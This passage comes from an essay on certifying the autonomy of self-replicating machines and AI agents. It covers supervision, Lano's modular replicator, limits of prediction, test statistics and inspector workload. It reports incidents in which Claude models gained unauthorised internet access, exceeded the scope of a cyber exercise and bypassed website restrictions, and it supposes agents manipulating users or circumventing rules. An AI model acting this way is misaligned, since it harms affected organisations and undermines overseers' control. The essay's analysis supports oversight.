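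New equipment can change what a machine can build without changing its level. If the delivery vehicle were given robot arms, it might be able to build a cell, but it would still be at SAE Level 4.

### Surroundings and supervisors

A machine's surroundings may differ from those described in its certificate without anyone realising. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

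Feng and colleagues consider a Level 5 agent easier to justify in a closed environment, where its actions cannot affect the outside world. The four incidents show how easily that justification can fail. An inspector who certifies an agent for a closed environment also has to keep checking that the environment is closed.

Users' behaviour can change too. They may stop reading what they approve, and Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent whose goals conflict with its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. The agent would then be weakening the supervision that its certificate depends on.

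Engineers can design a machine to stop when supervision ends. Freitas and Merkle quote the technical rules of BattleBots, a televised contest between armed robots. A robot's autonomous functions must be off at the start and switch on only by remote command. If the operator's transmitter stops sending, the robot must cut power to its wheels and weapons within one second. With a similar cut-out, the assembly cell would stop building when its technician went home. An owner might remove the cut-out, though, and it would not suit a lunar machine that is often out of contact.

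### Nineteen machines that copy the group

Machines can also do together what none of them can do alone. Lano (2024), in *Mechanical Self-replication*, divides von Neumann's constructor into small machines that each do one job. All of them consist of simple cube-shaped blocks, some of which can push or glue other blocks. With eight types of block, the design needs 19 machines:

| Machine | Number | Job |
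|---|---|---|
| Stick-Maker | 1 | Glues plain blocks into short sticks |
| Copier | 1 | Uses the sticks to copy the instruction tape |
| Sorter | 7 | Separates incoming blocks by type |
| Recycler | 8 | Loads blocks of one type onto matching carriers |
| Decoder | 1 | Matches the carriers to the tape and releases blocks in the right order |
| Builder | 1 | Glues the ordered blocks into machines |

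The group contains about 2,280 blocks and is meant to copy all its machines and the tape. The design is plausible but is still only an outline. Lano used computer simulations to show how the machines work individually, but has not shown how to arrange them, move parts between them or control the whole group. Lano suspects that the control unit is much more complex than von Neumann indicated.

An inspector who examined the 19 machines one at a time would find little to worry about, because each does a fixed job and makes no choices of its own. All of them would be near the bottom of most autonomy scales. Only Lano's Builder can assemble a machine. It could build another Builder if it received the right blocks in the right order, but it cannot put them in order itself. If the inspector counts only the parts a machine can get, a Builder on a warehouse shelf has rank 0, but the same Builder has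 no rank when it is beside a Decoder with a suitable tape, because it can then copy itself.

If a regulator puts Lano's Builder at level 1 and the other machines at level 0, the descending rule allows the Builder to make the other 18 but not a second Builder, so the group cannot make a complete copy of itself. However, the Builder, which finishes the product, cannot follow this rule because it glues whatever blocks arrive and has no information about what they will become. The Decoder sets the order of the blocks by following a tape that a person or the Copier supplied. The rule assumes that one machine builds another, but in this design several machines share the work.

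### Certifying the group

A regulator could treat all 19 machines as one builder and give them a single level. A second group would be at the same level as the first, so the rule would forbid the first group from building it. This solves the problem for a group the regulator knows about.

Knowing which groups to certify is harder. Lano's six types of machine allow 63 selections of one or more types, and 20 types would allow more than a million. Most selections would be useless, but the inspector has to find the dangerous ones. Suppose a company runs Lano's group without a Copier and supplies every instruction tape by hand. People can stop this group by withholding tapes. If someone then buys a Copier, the group may no longer need people, although nobody has altered any of the certified machines.

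The Responsible AI Institute's method of giving a group the risk tier of its riskiest member would not help, because the danger comes from combining the members. A group certificate would have to list the members and become invalid whenever a new one joined.

Designers might instead make unapproved combinations fail. Freitas and Merkle describe a tobacco plant with one gene that stops its seeds from germinating and another that suppresses the first. The plant can reproduce by pollinating itself, but if it crosses with ordinary tobacco, the two genes separate and the seeds cannot grow. By analogy, a machine could shut down when it detects an unfamiliar partner. Lano's machines are too simple for this, and Freitas and Merkle note that earlier genetic barriers to crossbreeding had only limited success.

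### The limits of prediction

Even if nothing changes after delivery, an inspector has to work out what a machine's products will build, what those products will build, and so on. Sayama, in *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem*, connects this task with Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

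In one version of the argument, a program M is supposed to work out whether any given program stops when it receives its own description. If M receives its own description, it has to work out what M does with that description. To do so, it has to work out what the M inside that calculation does, and so on without end, so it never reaches an answer.

Sayama points out that von Neumann's constructor goes through the same sequence physically, building a machine with the same description, which builds another, and so on. If a product is a static object, such as a drug that modified bacteria make, the outcome is clear as soon as the product exists, but the outcome of building an active machine depends on what the machine does next. Someone who watches a line of machines to see whether it ends might therefore have to watch forever.

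Sayama shows a close parallel between self-copying and Turing's argument but does not prove that inspectors can never judge a particular machine. A more directly relevant result, which Sayama attributes to Fred Cohen (1987), is that no algorithm can correctly identify every self-replicating program. If a perfect detector existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the detector on itself and copies itself only if the detector classifies it as unable to replicate. The detector would then be wrong whichever answer it gave.

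Both results concern procedures that must answer correctly in every case. An inspector may also answer "unsure" and refuse a certificate, which avoids the contradiction in Cohen's argument. Some safe machines would fail, but no dangerous machine would pass as long as the inspector approved only provably safe designs.

Such proofs are realistic for machines with a narrow purpose. Lano's Stick-Maker makes only sticks, and Lano's "Jacquard machines" make repeating patterns for parts such as tracks and walls. These products are inert, so every line of descent ends with them.

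Lano's Builder is much harder to certify because it can make anything, of any length, that fits within an area of five by five blocks. Even this limit may not apply to its descendants, since Lano notes that a slightly larger version, with room for five by six blocks, could build a larger version of itself. A physical limit on one machine is therefore reliable only if the machine can't build another with a looser limit.

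If a regulator has a complete list of machine types and knows what each can build, a computer can easily work out their ranks. It removes the types that build nothing, then those that could build only the types already removed, and repeats this second step until it can't remove any more. Every remaining type can start an endless line of descent. Compiling the list is the hard part, because a machine that accepts new instructions may be able to build types that no one has thought of.

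### Inspecting designs and testing behaviour

Inspecting a design can show that a machine cannot do something, even in conditions that nobody has tested. For example, a machine with no arms or other way to handle parts cannot assemble a vehicle. Inspection can also easily check compliance with several BattleBots rules, such as the requirement for a clearly visible light that shows when an autonomous function is on.

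But inspectors may not recognise which parts of a design matter. Freitas and Merkle quote a warning from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that even a thermostat turns many starting conditions into a few outcomes, and that people may overlook such control processes in a replicator unless they audit its inputs and outputs. Modern AI agents are especially hard to inspect because much of their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers rather than readable code.

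A test shows only how an agent behaves under the conditions of that test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a security exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. If each run independently had about a 21% chance of such a problem, an inspector who ran the exercise three times would see no problem about half the time, and one who ran it ten times would see none about 10% of the time.

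Rarer faults need far more tests. If a fault appears in a proportion p of runs, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the fault rate is below p, an inspector needs about 3/p clean runs:

| Fault rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |

The last row matters because a single fault among the 100,000 bottom-level machines of the six-level family could start another family. Ruling that out by testing alone would take more tests than the family has machines. An inspector would do better to confirm from the design that bottom-level machines have no means of building other machines, and use tests to look for mistakes in that judgement.

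### Agents that work around restrictions

A level is especially hard to check if it depends on when an agent stops to ask. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described unintended actions that Claude took on real websites. In most cases, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude could not finish a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic reported minimal real-world impact and considered these cases much less severe than its earlier security incidents.

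Feng's Levels 4 and 5 differ in how the agent handles obstacles. A Level 4 agent takes them to its user, while a Level 5 agent keeps trying solutions or finds a way to avoid them. An agent that usually asks but sometimes finds its own way around does not fit either level well. If it asks at 95% of obstacles, the chance that it asks at all 20 obstacles in a long job is only about 36%. A certificate that gives a maximum level would have to put this agent at Level 5, even though its user would normally experience it as Level 4.

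An agent that could finish its work sooner with a second agent of its own level might treat the descending rule's ban on creating one as another obstacle. An agent could also break the rule by accident if it failed to recognise that an action was consequential enough to need approval. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can recognise such actions reliably.

These cases do not show how common the behaviour is. Search Engine Journal notes that many of them began with unclear or impossible tasks, and that Anthropic did not measure how often agents act this way elsewhere. Anthropic has also introduced safeguards that detect and block such actions, and in its own tests they stopped every reported case. Blocking an action from outside the agent is a better basis for a certified level than relying on the agent to stop, although the safeguards may still miss new cases.

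Slow detection would be a serious problem with replicators. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* quotes one affected organisation's complaint that Anthropic took two months to detect and report an incident. If replicators doubled every week, one could become more than 250 in that time.

### How other products cope

Defenders of autonomy certificates can reply that all safety certification has these weaknesses. Certificates for other products also cover fixed configurations, and inspectors rely on tests that cannot find every fault. A safety case, for example, includes the scope within which its argument holds, and rules for automated driving already call for further checks after updates and sale. Regulators accept imperfect evidence because they can require a new certificate after a change and order a recall if they find a fault.

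This is a good answer to anyone who demands a permanent level or a perfect test. Certificates could also expire after a set time, so a machine would need a new inspection to keep building.

Recalls work less well when the products are builders, because a faulty builder may keep making products while people are still looking for the first ones. A car manufacturer knows roughly how many faulty cars it has sold, and those cars do not make more cars.

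Suppose a fault makes a machine build ten copies of itself, and every copy inherits the fault. If inspectors stop a proportion d of the copies before they start building, an average of 10(1 − d) copies of each faulty machine go on to build. The faulty population shrinks only if this number is below one, so inspectors have to stop more than 90% of the copies. If they stop 95%, each faulty machine has an average of 0.5 successors, and the fault dies out. If they stop 85%, the average is 1.5, and one faulty machine leads to about 58 in the tenth generation.

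Inspection can therefore be imperfect and still stop replication. But the calculation assumes that inspectors have an independent chance of noticing the fault in each copy. A test that missed it in the first machine may well miss it in identical copies too. Using several different kinds of inspection would be safer than repeating the same one.

### How many inspectors the rule would need

The workload also grows with the number of machines. Suppose each machine builds ten others, the scale has six levels, and each generation takes a month. Suppose also that an inspector needs one working day per machine and works 20 days a month.

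| Month | New machines | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 5 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 500 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 5,000 |

Inspecting the whole family would take one person 111,110 working days, or about 500 years of work. Ninety per cent of this time would go on bottom-level machines. Inspectors could not safely skip these, because the rule relies on bottom-level machines being unable to build.

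Certifying designs instead of individual machines would save most of the work. If every machine at a given level had the same design, inspectors would need to examine only five designs in depth and then confirm that each machine matched its design. At ten minutes per machine, the busiest month would need about 100 inspectors. This approach would suit a factory that makes standard products, but the mother robot and a coding agent that writes agents to order may produce a new design every time.

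Checking a sample would save time too, but it would miss rare faults. If inspectors examined 3,000 of the 100,000 bottom-level machines and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 100 were faulty, which is still far too many.

Automated inspection could keep up with much larger numbers. After its security incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The review found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. But an earlier automated search had missed a set of records containing one of the four, which staff found while preparing records for METR. An automated inspector for self-replicating machines could also miss things, and if it used the same AI model as the builder, the two might overlook the same problems.
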